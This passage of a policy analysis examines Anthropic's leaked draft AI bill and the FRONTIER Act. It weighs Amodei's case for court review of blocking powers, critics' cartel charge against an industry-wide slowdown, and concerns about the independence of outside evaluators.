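In the December post, Amodei argued that using the courts serves the public interest. He wrote that an agency with unlimited power to block models doesn't have to follow a careful procedure and may approve things more easily, while one that must justify itself to a court tends to be more rigorous. He named no agency as an example. The argument is plausible for routine decisions, because officials who must give reasons will probably examine the evidence more closely. It is weaker in an emergency, because preparing the reasons takes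 time. The FRONTIER Act also addresses part of his concern by requiring the Secretary to put the facts and reasons for a final order in writing and state what would end it.

The draft is more revealing than Anthropic's public endorsements because the company didn't write it for the public. Like Anthropic's public framework, it included outside evaluations and a blocking power, but it made both less burdensome for developers. Self-protection best explains the blocking rules, and haste may account for some of the preemption language, as Amodei claims.

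### The cartel charge

A month before the bill leaked, critics accused Anthropic of wanting permission to form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to restrict competition. They were responding to a separate proposal in Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which suggested that the major AI companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices to verify the slowdown. Within a day of its publication, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to host evaluators. Cimino later said the essay's ideas were too new to have gone into the draft bill.

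Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, argued against the essay in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The word "cartel" came from David Sacks, whom Erickson quotes as telling the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law for them. But Amodei made a more modest request in the passage Erickson cites as the strongest evidence, writing that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Enabling the discussions might mean a formal exemption or only an assurance that officials wouldn't prosecute, and Amodei doesn't specify which there.

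The worry about competition is still legitimate. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900. If they agreed to sell 22.5 each, the price would rise to 55 and each would earn about 1,013 at their customers' expense. Either firm could then earn about 1,139 by secretly selling 33.75 units, so a cartel needs a way to detect cheating. Inspectors with office badges could detect it, just as they could verify a sincere agreement about safety.

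A pacing agreement would limit how fast companies develop more capable models, not how much they sell or what they charge, but it could still be profitable. If two developers each spent $10 billion a year trying to outdo the other and both cut that to $8 billion, each would save $2 billion a year without falling behind the other, while customers would wait longer for better models. If the extra time prevented a catastrophe, the public might gain much more than it lost. An antitrust authority would need to know whether the companies were using the time for safety work.

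A voluntary agreement to slow down would benefit competitors outside it rather than burden them. Erickson says Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so Meta could catch up if Anthropic and OpenAI paused for that long. Erickson's fear makes more sense if the government forces everyone to slow down, because the two leaders could then keep their lead while spending less. The waiting periods Amodei now wants in law could have that effect, depending on whether they apply to companies that are still behind.

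Erickson also argues that large companies can easily afford the fixed cost of audits while start-ups can't, and that Amodei's essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as people used its models more. The argument about audits has little relevance to the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluations, which apply only to companies with billions in revenue. Anthropic had opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability, and Cimino said the federal draft preserved liability under state common law.

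The complaint about the evaluators is harder to dismiss. Amodei named METR as the kind of group that should work inside the companies, and Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson adds that wealthy Anthropic investors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also fund AI safety groups, and he expects the government's expert advisers to come from nonprofits with the same donors. A competitor would be right to ask about such ties, though they don't prove that an evaluator would favor Anthropic. Anthropic's draft would have let evaluators vouch for their own independence. The FRONTIER Act would require them to report their funding, and would require Commerce to revoke the license of any evaluator that lost its independence from the industry.
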